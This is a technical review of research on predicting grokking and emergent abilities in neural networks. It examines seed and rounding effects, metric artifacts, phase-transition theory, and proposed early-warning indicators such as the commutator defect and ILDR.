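Runs with the same seed can still produce different results, because computers store numbers to limited precision and the order in which they add terms can change the total. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A processor that splits a sum among four threads adds the terms in a different order than it would with one thread, so the results differ slightly.

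Ootani tested whether such differences matter by training the network on addition modulo 10 twice for each of 300 seeds, once on one thread and once on four. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights and the same training examples in the same order. A run counted as grokking if its best test accuracy reached 70 percent. Changing from one thread to four flipped the outcome for 49 seeds: 28 gained the ability and 21 lost it. One seed fell from 80 percent accuracy to 0, and another rose from 25 to 100. The overall rate hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four, and the data rule out a shift of more than about seven percentage points. Switching from a CPU to a GPU, at a higher weight decay, flipped 19 of 100 seeds, but the total number of successes was 86 on one and 85 on the other.

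If every change of rounding drew a new outcome at random, at the same success rates, about 115 of the 300 pairs in the thread experiment and 25 of the 100 pairs in the processor experiment would disagree. Fewer pairs disagreed in the thread experiment, so the seed still affects the outcome a good deal there. It may have little effect in the processor experiment, but that count is uncertain because it ranges from 8 to 23 as the accuracy criterion moves between 60 and 80 percent.

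Rounding errors affect any experiment that compares a normal run with an altered run from the same seed. If only one of them groks, either the alteration or the rounding may be the cause, and only the rates of grokking over many pairs can separate the two. Ootani recommends reporting these rates, fixing the thread count and the device, and treating a dramatic result from one run as a hypothesis to test. He leaves open whether larger models are as sensitive, since averaging over many parameters may damp the rounding errors.

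Ootani's advice comes from three of his own early findings that proved wrong. Changing the thread count seemed to reduce the grokking rate from 95 to 55 percent, and using a graphics processor seemed to reduce it from 95 to 45 percent. Both effects vanished in the paired experiments. In the third case, the network seemed unable to learn $(a\cdot b+c\cdot d)$ modulo 10. Ootani classes all three as seed effects, but this one seems different in kind to me, because all ten seeds had failed. Those runs had trained on about 8 percent of the possible inputs, and when he raised that to 40 percent, all five seeds succeeded. Running more seeds at the original setting would have reinforced the false conclusion.

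A small pilot can also miss grokking by chance. On a related task, none of three seeds grokked with 20 percent of the inputs, but three of ten did in a larger test. If the true rate is 30 percent, all three seeds in a pilot will fail about a third of the time.

### Success and failure as two clusters

If seeds merely shifted a result a little up or down, averaging a few runs would deal with the problem. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues show why it often doesn't. In their addition task, which they ran with 200 seeds at each model size, the scores at many sizes fell into the two groups mentioned earlier, a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. The average accuracy at a given size is then

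$$\text{average}=p\,a_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,a_{\text{failure}}$$

where $p$ is the share of successful runs and the two $a$ terms are the average accuracies within each cluster.

Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs 5 percent, and a somewhat larger model raises the probability of success $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The average score rises from 39 to 56 percent. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 36 percent chance of seeing a jump from 5 to 90 percent, a 16 percent chance of seeing a drop from 90 to 5, and a 48 percent chance of seeing no change. The jump would look like a threshold in model size, even though the larger model was only somewhat more likely to succeed.

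Averaging successful and failed runs together can also make a larger model look worse. On a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. The accuracy of successful runs rose steadily with width, so the dip came entirely from a change in how many runs succeeded.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with about 500 million parameters, and randomized its last attention layer and its output layer. They then retrained it 80 times, each with a different random seed, on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most models scored near 0 because they did not produce valid answers. At 10 percent, the models split into a group near 0 and a group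 at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. Most of this jump therefore came from learning to answer in the right format. The runs started from the same lower layers, which probably makes them more alike than separately trained models would be.

A grammar experiment used small transformers trained from scratch, again with 80 seeds. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. The sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the rules because only the second gives a grammatical question. In some data mixtures, most runs settled firmly on one rule or the other, and the failed runs had learned to move the first auxiliary.

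Such failures are useful as controls because they use the same recipe and training data as the successful runs, which blocked runs often don't. An indicator that responds to any reorganization inside the network would go off in both groups, so comparing them would show that it isn't specific to the capability transition.

### Is the jump only in the scoring?

The jump could instead come from the test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many such abilities appear abrupt because researchers score them all-or-nothing.

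If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability $q$, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^5$. As $q$ climbs from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9, the score for whole answers rises from 0.2 percent to 3 percent to 59 percent. The model improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect, because 100 questions will usually show no correct answers when the true rate is 0.2 percent.

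Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is less striking if most of the tests use those metrics anyway. More direct evidence came from another model family, LaMDA, where the jumps they examined disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

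Other abilities keep their threshold under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed at the guessing level until the overall training loss had fallen to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean progress on the task. A simple case supports them. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. Spreading its confidence evenly improves the score to 0.75, even though the model still knows none of the answers. Once the loss had fallen below 2.2, performance climbed gradually, so the results show a threshold but not a sudden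 jump.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on their clusters. For the addition task, they replaced exact match with the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and the two clusters remained. On MMLU, the distribution of losses across runs also had more than one peak, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the true distribution had a single peak. But random variation between runs does not always produce clusters. Across 80 seeds, the loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak.

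Part of the disagreement is about which continuous measure to use. A model that always gets the same one of 40 digits wrong scores 97.5 percent by digits and 0 by whole answers. Zhao and colleagues measured the worst digit because averaging hides this kind of failure. Schaeffer and colleagues also had only one GPT-3 model at each of four sizes, so the smooth line through their results doesn't show how models trained from other seeds would have turned out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

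In the small-model experiments, it is clearer that the jumps are not produced by the metric. The answer in Ootani's addition task is a single digit, so there is no $q^5$ effect, and the test loss stays at the level of guessing before it falls sharply. In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues saw the jump in the probability of a single token. The accuracy threshold still affects which runs count as successes. At one weight decay, 90 percent of Ootani's runs grokked with a threshold of 70 percent accuracy, but only 70 percent did with a threshold of 80 percent.

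On tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, early warning is easy because the probability the model gives each correct digit rises long before it gets whole answers right, and that probability takes almost no effort to measure. A more elaborate indicator tested on such a task should have to outperform this measurement.

### What happens when researchers keep only the clean runs

In real transitions, accuracy often rises in stages, slips back or starts rising almost at once, which makes it hard to say when the transition occurred. Researchers who need a clear transition time therefore have good reason to screen their runs, and Lin and Wang (2026) report exactly how they screened theirs in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They were studying how a brief change in weight decay, made while test accuracy was still flat, shifts the time of generalization.

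Their main task was to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. They trained 1,000 networks. A run qualified if it took at least 5,000 epochs after fitting the training set to reach 60 percent test accuracy, rose from 55 to 75 percent in under 1,000 epochs, and finished with at least 95 percent. Only 177 runs reached that final accuracy, and 105 met all the criteria. They analyzed the first 30 of these in order of seed. For sparse parity they also excluded runs whose accuracy fell during the rise, and 24 of 508 remained. Networks grokked modular addition so consistently that the team used 16 seeds without screening.

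This screening suits their question, but it would make an early-warning indicator look better than it is. The screened set contains no failures, so it can't be used to count false alarms. An indicator that went off in all 177 successful runs and in a fifth of the 823 others would look perfect on the 105 clean runs. Over the full 1,000 runs, it would raise 342 alarms, nearly half of them false.

Screening also lengthens warning times, because every accepted run has a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs. In these runs, an alarm that simply goes off when the network has fitted its training set would come at least that long before the rise. In the excluded runs with short plateaus, it might leave hardly any time. Nobody watching a live run can apply the screening criteria, because they depend on what happens later. Boettiger and Hastings found the same flaw in studies of historical collapses, where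 researchers select cases because they ended in collapse.

The clean runs may also differ from the rest in their mechanism. Lin and Wang suggest that a long plateau on the odd-or-even task requires weight decay to shrink the weights about as fast as training grows them for thousands of epochs, which would explain why such runs are rare. In the selected runs, the weight norm stayed within about 4 percent of its value at the start of the plateau. An indicator based on the norm would have almost nothing to detect there, even if it worked well on the runs that the screening removed.

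## Should an abrupt transition give advance warning at all?

Early-warning statistics such as rising variance come from a theory of how systems recover from small disturbances. The theory predicts warning before some abrupt changes and none before others. An indicator could therefore fail on grokking either because the indicator is poor or because grokking is a change that gives no such warning.

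### Why slow recovery raises variance

Take a quantity that fluctuates around a stable value, and let $x$ be its distance from that value. In the simplest model, a pull proportional to $x$ brings it back while noise knocks it about:

$$dx=-\lambda x\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $dW$ is a fresh random kick at each instant. Without noise, $x$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so a disturbance falls to 37 percent of its initial size after a time $1/\lambda$, called the recovery time.

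With noise, the pull removes variance at a rate of $2\lambda V$ and the kicks add it at a rate of $\sigma^2$. The variance $V$ settles where the two balance:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2\lambda V+\sigma^2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

New disturbances are independent of old ones, so two measurements taken $\Delta t$ apart are correlated only through the part of the old disturbances that has not yet decayed. Their autocorrelation is therefore $e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$.

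Critical slowing down means that $\lambda$ falls toward zero. Suppose it drops from 1 to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, with one measurement per unit of time. The recovery time rises from 1 to 10, the variance from $0.5\sigma^2$ to $5\sigma^2$, and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90.

An ordinary training schedule can produce part of this warning signal when no transition is approaching. If a developer cuts the learning rate tenfold in plain gradient descent, recovery takes ten times as many steps, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance falls, because smaller steps also let in less noise. A rise in both statistics is therefore better evidence of an approaching transition than a rise in autocorrelation alone.

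### Continuous transitions and jumps

The pull $\lambda$ corresponds to the curvature at the bottom of a valley where a ball rests. In a continuous (second-order) transition, the bottom flattens until the old resting place becomes unstable and the new one grows out of it. Since $\lambda$ has to pass through zero, recovery has to slow down first. In a first-order transition, two separate valleys exist side by side, and what changes is which one is deeper. The ball can cross between them while both are still steep.

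Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks simple enough to show both kinds. The networks are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by weights. Suppose the data contains a feature of strength $\eta$. The network represents it with a strength $s$, which is the product of one weight from each layer, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ pulls all the weights toward zero. With $L$ layers that share the work equally, the loss is

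$$\tfrac12(s-\eta)^2+\tfrac{L\beta}{2}\,s^{2/L}$$

When a network has not learned the feature, $s=0$, and a small nudge to its weights decays at a rate $\lambda$. In a two-layer network, the data pulls on each weight in proportion to the other weight, which partly cancels the penalty, so $\lambda=\beta-\eta$. In a three-layer network, the pull on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is negligible because both are tiny, so $\lambda=\beta$.

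Let $\eta=0.8$. If an experimenter slowly lowers the penalty on the two-layer network from 1.8 to 0.9, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1, which produces the warning calculated above. Below 0.8 the network begins to learn the feature, gradually at first. For the three-layer network, learning the feature gives the lower loss once the penalty is below about 0.29. But $\lambda$ is still about 0.29 at that point, and the network stays at $s=0$, which is now a metastable state. The network can leave it only if noise carries it over the barrier between the two valleys.

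If the same three-layer network has already learned the feature and the experimenter raises the penalty, the learned state survives past 0.29 and disappears only at about 0.35, where the valley merges with the top of the barrier. The valley flattens as the penalty approaches that value, so recovery does slow down. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means an abrupt loss of an ability can give a warning that an abrupt gain of the same ability does not.

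Ecologists call the disappearance of a valley a fold, and the yeast and cyanobacteria collapses mentioned earlier were folds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated another in *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, raising the grazing rate on a network of pastures in small steps and letting the plants settle each time. The vegetation collapsed abruptly, but the equivalent of $\lambda$ approached zero beforehand, so abruptness alone doesn't rule out a warning.

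Noise can cut that warning short. Near a fold, $\lambda$ shrinks only as the square root of the remaining distance, so a system has to cover 99 percent of the distance before $\lambda$ falls tenfold. If noise tips it out of the valley with a quarter of the distance left, $\lambda$ has only halved. Boettiger and colleagues list switches driven by internal noise among the abrupt changes that critical slowing down is not expected to precede. They also describe a gradual change that raises variance and autocorrelation without leading to an abrupt one.

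Jumps that begin locally are a partial exception. As vapor cools, tiny droplets form and mostly evaporate, until one becomes large enough to keep growing. An observer who knows what a droplet looks like and can detect that one will know about the change before most of the vapor has condensed. The warning lasts only as long as the droplet takes to spread.

### Evidence that grokking is a jump

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyzes two tasks, modular addition and a cubic polynomial, and calculates how strongly each first-layer neuron should align with the feature that solves the task. Before the transition, every neuron's alignment fluctuates around zero. At the transition, a second favored value appears well away from zero, and some neurons move to it while the rest stay near zero, somewhat like droplets forming in a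 vapor.

Their control settings are the amount of data, the network width and the training noise. For addition modulo 401, their equations show the mixed state beginning at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ending at about 0.175, with the error falling by about 30 percent in between. For the polynomial task, they also trained ensembles of 200 networks, and the transition became sharper as the networks and the data grew, as the theory requires.

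If this account is right, the average neuron gives no warning, but a few outliers in the weight distribution might. Rubin and colleagues suggest tracking such outliers to measure how close a model is to grokking. However, their theory describes networks that have finished training, so it can predict which settings allow the feature but not when a given run will acquire it. Their approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, the most conspicuous part of grokking.

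Ersoy and Wiesner measured how long a three-layer network with 170 parameters took to learn two features. From random initial weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it from a state that a stronger penalty had produced, with only one feature learned, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. When it started with neither feature learned, it took more than 10,000 epochs. They repeated each experiment with 50 seeds. In another version with only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply.

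They attribute the escape to the randomness of the batches on which the network trains. A formula from chemistry gives the average wait $\tau$ for random kicks to carry a system over a barrier of height $\Delta E$:

$$\ln\tau=\text{constant}+\frac{\Delta E}{T},\qquad T\propto\frac{\text{learning rate}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Across five learning rates, the measured waits fitted this line with an $R^2$ of 0.991. This fit is less decisive than it looks, because waits inversely proportional to the learning rate would still give an $R^2$ of about 0.91 on the same plot.

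This account is the least encouraging for early warning. A network that has spent 5,000 epochs in a metastable state has the same chance of escaping in the next epoch as it had at the start, so an indicator has nothing to track until the escape begins. The best available forecast would be a probability of escape per step, calculated from the noise and the height of the barrier.

There are several reasons to doubt that ordinary grokking works this way. One is that the paper gives two values for the penalty in its main trapping experiment, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in the plot's caption. According to the equations above, learning the second feature lowers the loss only when the penalty is below about 0.29, so at 0.32 the network would have been leaving the better state for a worse one. The version with 25 examples used a penalty of 0.0025 and does not have this problem.

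A second reason is that networks still grokked when Truong and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, trained on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches.

The spread between runs also suggests that they don't escape a single barrier at random. If they did, the standard deviation of the waiting times would equal their mean, but Kataria's runs typically varied by only about 8 percent. Barak and colleagues argued against random search in sparse parity on similar grounds. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

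### Does the landscape contain a barrier?

Two other teams looked for signs of a jump in standard arithmetic tasks. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, estimated how many parameter settings of a transformer give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Under a first-order account like that of Rubin and colleagues, one would expect a bottleneck, with few settings between memorizing and generalizing, but Zhang and colleagues found none. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes the resulting puzzle of why training lingers among memorizing settings even though generalizing ones are reachable and far more numerous, and the training loss falls steadily on the way to them.

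Zhang and colleagues compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, which then settles very slowly into a more stable arrangement. On this view, recovery would probably be slow from the start of the plateau. Detecting slow recovery would then show that the network was still settling, but not how much longer this would take.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether grokking is a true transition or just a steep curve. A true transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows. They used the modulus as the system's size, trained a small transformer on moduli from 53 to 397 with 50 seeds per condition, and varied the share of the table used for training. For each trained network, they measured how concentrated its internal activity was in five directions.

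The change got sharper as the modulus increased, around a training share of roughly 40 percent. The variation between seeds peaked near that share, and the peak kept growing with the modulus, whereas it would have leveled off if the curve were merely steep. It was still unclear whether the change is a jump. In a first-order transition, which is a jump, the seeds should split into two groups at the boundary. They formed only one, but another statistic at the two largest moduli suggested a jump.

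The growing variation resembles the rise in variance before a continuous transition, but it occurs between finished runs, so a developer watching one run cannot measure it. A team with many small runs could use it to find the amount of data at which grokking begins.

### Steady progress toward a threshold

The rival view is that the network progresses continuously throughout the plateau, but accuracy rises only when this progress passes a threshold. The circuit measurements of Nanda and colleagues, the growing weights in sparse parity, and the precursor circuit that Howe found forming before induction all support this view. The two views can also describe different parts of the same process. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, presents the two-valley picture as a useful abstraction and notes that the components of the addition circuit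 are measurable before the jump.

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved a version of this process exactly. In their simplest model, positive examples are numbers above 1, negative examples are numbers below −1, and the model has to learn a threshold $b$ that separates them. In one of their examples $b$ starts at 21, far too high, and training moves it toward 0.7:

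$$\frac{db}{dt}=0.7-b,\qquad b(t)=0.7+20.3\,e^{-t}$$

The test error is 50 percent at $t=1$, 46 percent at $t=2$ and 25 percent at $t=3$. It reaches zero at $t=4.2$, when the threshold $b$ falls below 1. But $b$ starts falling much earlier, from 21 at the start to 8.2 at $t=1$ and 3.4 at $t=2$. Anyone who could measure $b$ could therefore forecast when the model would reach perfect accuracy while its error was still close to chance.

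Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition because the error falls continuously to zero. Just before it reaches zero, the error is proportional to the remaining time raised to a power called the critical exponent, which is 1 in this model and $(D+1)/2$ in a version with $D$-dimensional data. But the equation for $b$ has the same form as the one for $x$ at the start of this section, with $\lambda=1$ throughout, so a disturbance to $b$ dies away as fast at the transition as it does long before. Variance and autocorrelation would therefore give no warning of this continuous transition, although a direct measure of progress would give ample warning.

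Training time drives this transition, whereas the theory of slowing down concerns an outside condition that changes how stable the system is. The model also leaves out much of real training, because it is given its features and learns only the decision boundary. Even so, it shows that the label "second-order" is not enough to determine whether an indicator based on recovery should work.

### Training as a transient

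The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that the system has settled and that $\lambda$ changes slowly compared with the recovery time. According to the earlier objection, a network in training never settles. Boettiger and colleagues mention long transients as another source of sudden change without critical slowing down, because a system can drift for a long time and then move quickly even though its surroundings have not changed.

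In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, networks have little time to settle after a disturbance before they grok. With their reference learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, each step shrinks the weights by 0.1 percent, so weight decay acts over about 1,000 steps. Networks held at their usual norm grokked after about 4,100 steps. If recovery from a disturbance normally took 1,000 steps and slowed tenfold, it would take 10,000 steps, more than twice the time to grokking. Only disturbances that normally fade much faster could reveal the slowdown before the network groks.

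Some researchers think that training does settle in most directions and drifts slowly in a few, like a ball rolling along the floor of a steep valley. The position along the floor could then act as the slow driver, and an indicator would have to measure recovery across the valley. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 83 percent of the variance in the weights' path. It proposes that the sideways directions become unstable before the network groks, which would slow recovery. However, its curvature measurement only retrospectively distinguished tasks that grokked from tasks that did not, and the paper acknowledges that local curvature may not be enough to predict grokking.

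One reply to the objection is to ramp the penalty slowly, as described earlier, so that the network settles at each value. However, the direction of the ramp matters because of hysteresis. As the penalty rises, the network loses features through folds, which should give warning. When the penalty is lowered, a network of three or more layers stays where it is until noise carries it over the barrier, which may happen without warning. An indicator that works while the penalty rises has therefore been tested only on losses of ability, but developers want warning of gains.

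The other reply is to perturb the network and see how it responds. In the weight decay experiments mentioned earlier, Lin and Wang saved the complete state of each run at many points on the plateau. They briefly changed the weight decay in copies of the run, then restored it and recorded how much earlier or later each copy generalized. The study covered 70 runs and 239,260 copies.

Early in the plateau, the size and direction of a change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in when the model generalized. Later, larger increases reliably brought generalization forward, and larger decreases delayed it. In one run that generalized at about epoch 9,600, this pattern appeared around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. Late changes also no longer led to solutions separated from the original by a barrier of high test loss.

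This counts against the idea that the network stays unchanged in a metastable state, since such a network should respond to a push in the same way throughout the plateau. The evidence comes from screened runs with long, clean plateaus, at least for two of the three tasks. Lin and Wang measured how much a push shifted the time of generalization, not how the network recovered from it. They could know the shift only after training each copy until it generalized, so this measurement could not serve as a live alarm.

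Testing recovery directly would take less compute. An experimenter could copy a run, slightly change the copy's weights, train both on the same batches and track the distance between them. If the distance shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, the experimenter can estimate the recovery rate $\lambda$ within a few recovery times, without waiting for the transition.

It is hard to choose which direction to nudge the network in. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated population of juveniles, adults and predators in which the warning appeared only in the juvenile counts, and only when the disturbance hit the juveniles alone. A network can be nudged in far more directions. In one with 230,000 parameters, a random nudge typically puts only about 0.2 percent of its length along any particular direction, so the slow recovery that serves as the warning could be hidden by the recovery in all the other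 directions.

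## Which indicators have been proposed, and what did their first tests show?

Few teams have measured how a network recovers from a small perturbation. Most proposed indicators track something else that changes during the plateau, such as the shape of the loss curve, the path of the weights, the activity of the neurons or the losses on individual examples. Several change before grokking, but it is much less certain that they stay unchanged when no transition is coming, because most of the first tests included few or no runs without one.

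### Early proposals

Notsawo and colleagues proposed in 2023 that oscillations in the loss early in training show whether a network will later grok. Howe, who used the oscillations as a baseline in his experiments, points out that they predict only whether grokking will happen. Because they don't predict when, they have no lead time to measure.

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the parameters can move without raising the loss. The volume of nearby parameter settings that raise the loss by less than $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{c}$, where $c$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $x^2+y^2$, the region below $\varepsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $c=1$. If the loss is $x^2$, $y$ can move freely and the area grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $c=\tfrac12$. A change in $c$ during training suggests that the network has moved to a simpler or more complex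 solution. Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide transformer training into stages, but Howe classes their method as retrospective.

Another early proposal concerns how neurons share information. Suppose two neurons are on or off at random, and a third is on when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three look unrelated, but together they determine the third, which is called synergy. Three neurons that copy each other are redundant. A quantity called O-information is −1 bit in the synergistic case and +1 bit in the redundant case.

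Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy between neurons in a small network learning addition modulo 97. They sorted its 250 hidden neurons into ten groups and tracked the most synergistic combination of groups, expecting synergy to rise as neurons combined into a general solution. With five seeds per setting, synergy peaked early at weight decays of 0.1 and 2, where the networks later grokked, and was lower at 10 and 50, where they did not. The runs that did not grok serve as partial controls, but their weight decay was far higher, which may itself explain the lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues call for statistical tests and experiments on more models before anyone relies on the peak.

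### Swapping two training steps

Xu proposed the commutator defect, which measures whether the order of two training steps matters. From the current parameters, a program takes a step on a batch of examples A and then a step on another batch B. It then returns to the starting point and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect compares the two end points:

$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

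Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the parameters after each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at the starting point, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the loss has no curvature, the gradients are the same everywhere and the order makes no difference. Xu thinks curvature builds up in directions across the weights' nearly straight path before a network groks, so the defect should rise before test accuracy does.

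For example, a network might have a single weight, currently at 3. Batch A pulls the weight toward 1 and batch B pulls it toward −1, each with a force equal to the weight's distance from that target. With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the weight to 2.8 and then to 2.42, while training on B and then A moves it to 2.6 and then to 2.44. The end points differ by 0.02. Dividing this difference by the product of the two initial steps, 0.2 × 0.4, gives a defect of 0.25.

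If the weight starts at 1.1 instead, the end points again differ by 0.02, because the curvature is the same everywhere. But the initial steps are 0.01 and 0.21, so the defect is 9.5, which is 38 times as large. The defect can therefore rise because the gradients shrink, as they do when a network finishes fitting its training data. With the loss that most classifiers use, curvature tends to shrink along with the gradients, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Distinguishing shrinking gradients from a change in curvature would require the gradient sizes as well as the defect.

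Xu's program measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps, each time taking the median across five pairs of batches. It signaled an alarm when this median exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level. Each pair takes about as much computation as four training steps.

The two main test tasks were the command task (SCAN) and the bracket task (Dyck) described earlier. On the command task, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The run-by-run results show an alarm 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking in all 15, although Xu reports only 14 in the text. Xu had earlier found the same order in 43 runs on modular arithmetic.

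These leads depend heavily on when grokking counts as complete. The main results use the first of three successive tests with at least 98 percent accuracy. Xu also analyzed six of the seed and learning-rate combinations with a looser criterion, the first test to reach 95 percent. The average lead then fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 on the bracket task, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on the command task. So on the bracket task, most of the reported lead fell after the network had reached 95 percent accuracy.

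### Does the warning grow with the length of the run?

Xu fitted a power law to the 11 command runs in which the alarm came first:

$$\Delta t=0.149\;t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.18}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the lead time and $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network grokked. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.990. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs give proportionally more warning, which would be useful because slow runs are more expensive.

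The law cannot hold for long runs, because beyond about 39,000 steps it gives a lead longer than the run itself. Xu's slowest run grokked at step 115,000, with a measured lead of 112,000 steps. The law gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for that run, which would put the alarm 25,000 steps before training began. The corresponding law for the bracket task fails in the same way beyond about 51,000 steps.

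The close fit is also weak evidence that the defect tracks anything. The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so if alarms always come early in the run, the lead nearly equals the grokking step. Replacing Xu's alarms with a fixed alarm at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, which requires no measurement of the network, and repeating the fit gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The exponent exceeds 1 because 1,000 steps is a smaller share of a longer run.

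A better test is whether a later alarm means later grokking. On the command task it does to some extent, but the alarms fell between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Much of that range comes from the learning rate, which the developer already knows. Among runs with the same learning rate, the alarm's timing does little to predict when the network will grok. In three bracket runs the alarm went off at step 200, about as early as the rule allows, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, grokked last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm, at step 13,500, grokked first, at step 29,000.

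### What happened in Xu's runs without grokking?

Xu also trained six networks without weight decay, three on each task. None of them grokked, and Xu reports this as zero false positives. But a false positive is an alarm in a run where the network doesn't grok, and the paper doesn't report whether there were any alarms in these six runs.

Xu's modular arithmetic experiments give some reason to expect false alarms. Curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in the networks that did not grok, well above the tenfold rise the alarm rule requires, though the defect must also exceed 20.

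The direction of the difference between the two end points may be a more specific signal. Before grokking on the bracket task, this difference aligned two to three times as strongly with the directions in which the network was learning as with random directions. Without weight decay, the ratio stayed near 1. However, Xu compared only four broad phases of training, and one of them, the period just before grokking, can be identified only afterwards.

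Xu then tried to change the defect deliberately. To raise it, some runs received repeated noise or a single large push. To lower it, Xu removed or penalized the part of each gradient that pointed away from the main directions of the weights' path. The effects differed by task:

| Change | Modular arithmetic | Command task | Bracket task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single large push | No effect | No grokking within the budget | About 50 percent faster |
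| Repeated noise | No effect | Faster | About 40 percent faster |
| Remove the sideways gradient | No grokking | More than twice as slow | About 50 percent slower |
| Penalize the sideways gradient | No grokking | No grokking within the budget | Slower |

Xu reports a 32 percent gain from noise on the command task, relative to the fastest unaltered run. But that run took about 9,500 steps and the noisy one about 8,500, a gain of roughly 11 percent. A 32 percent gain would fit a comparison run of about 12,500 steps.

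Xu concludes that movement across the main path is necessary for grokking. The experiments support that conclusion, but they don't show that the defect is a good early-warning indicator. A network confined to the directions it has already used will have trouble learning anything new, whatever its defect. A good indicator must also rise before transitions and stay low otherwise, whether or not it causes them, and these interventions don't test that.

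### Do the answers separate before accuracy rises?

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at how the network represents its inputs just before the output layer. For modular multiplication, all pairs with the same answer form a class. If the network has found the rule, pairs from one class should lie close together and far from the other classes. ILDR, short for Inter/Intra-class Distance Ratio, is

$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centers}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own class center}}$$

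If class centers are typically 3 units apart and examples are 2 units from their own center, the ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. If these distances change to 4 and 1, the ratio rises to 16. Golwala computes it on test examples only, so memorizing the training set can't raise it directly. The ratio might rise early because the classes can begin to separate before the output layer can use the separation.

The alarm goes off when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one seed and then kept it fixed. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm always came before grokking, by 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average). The networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900.

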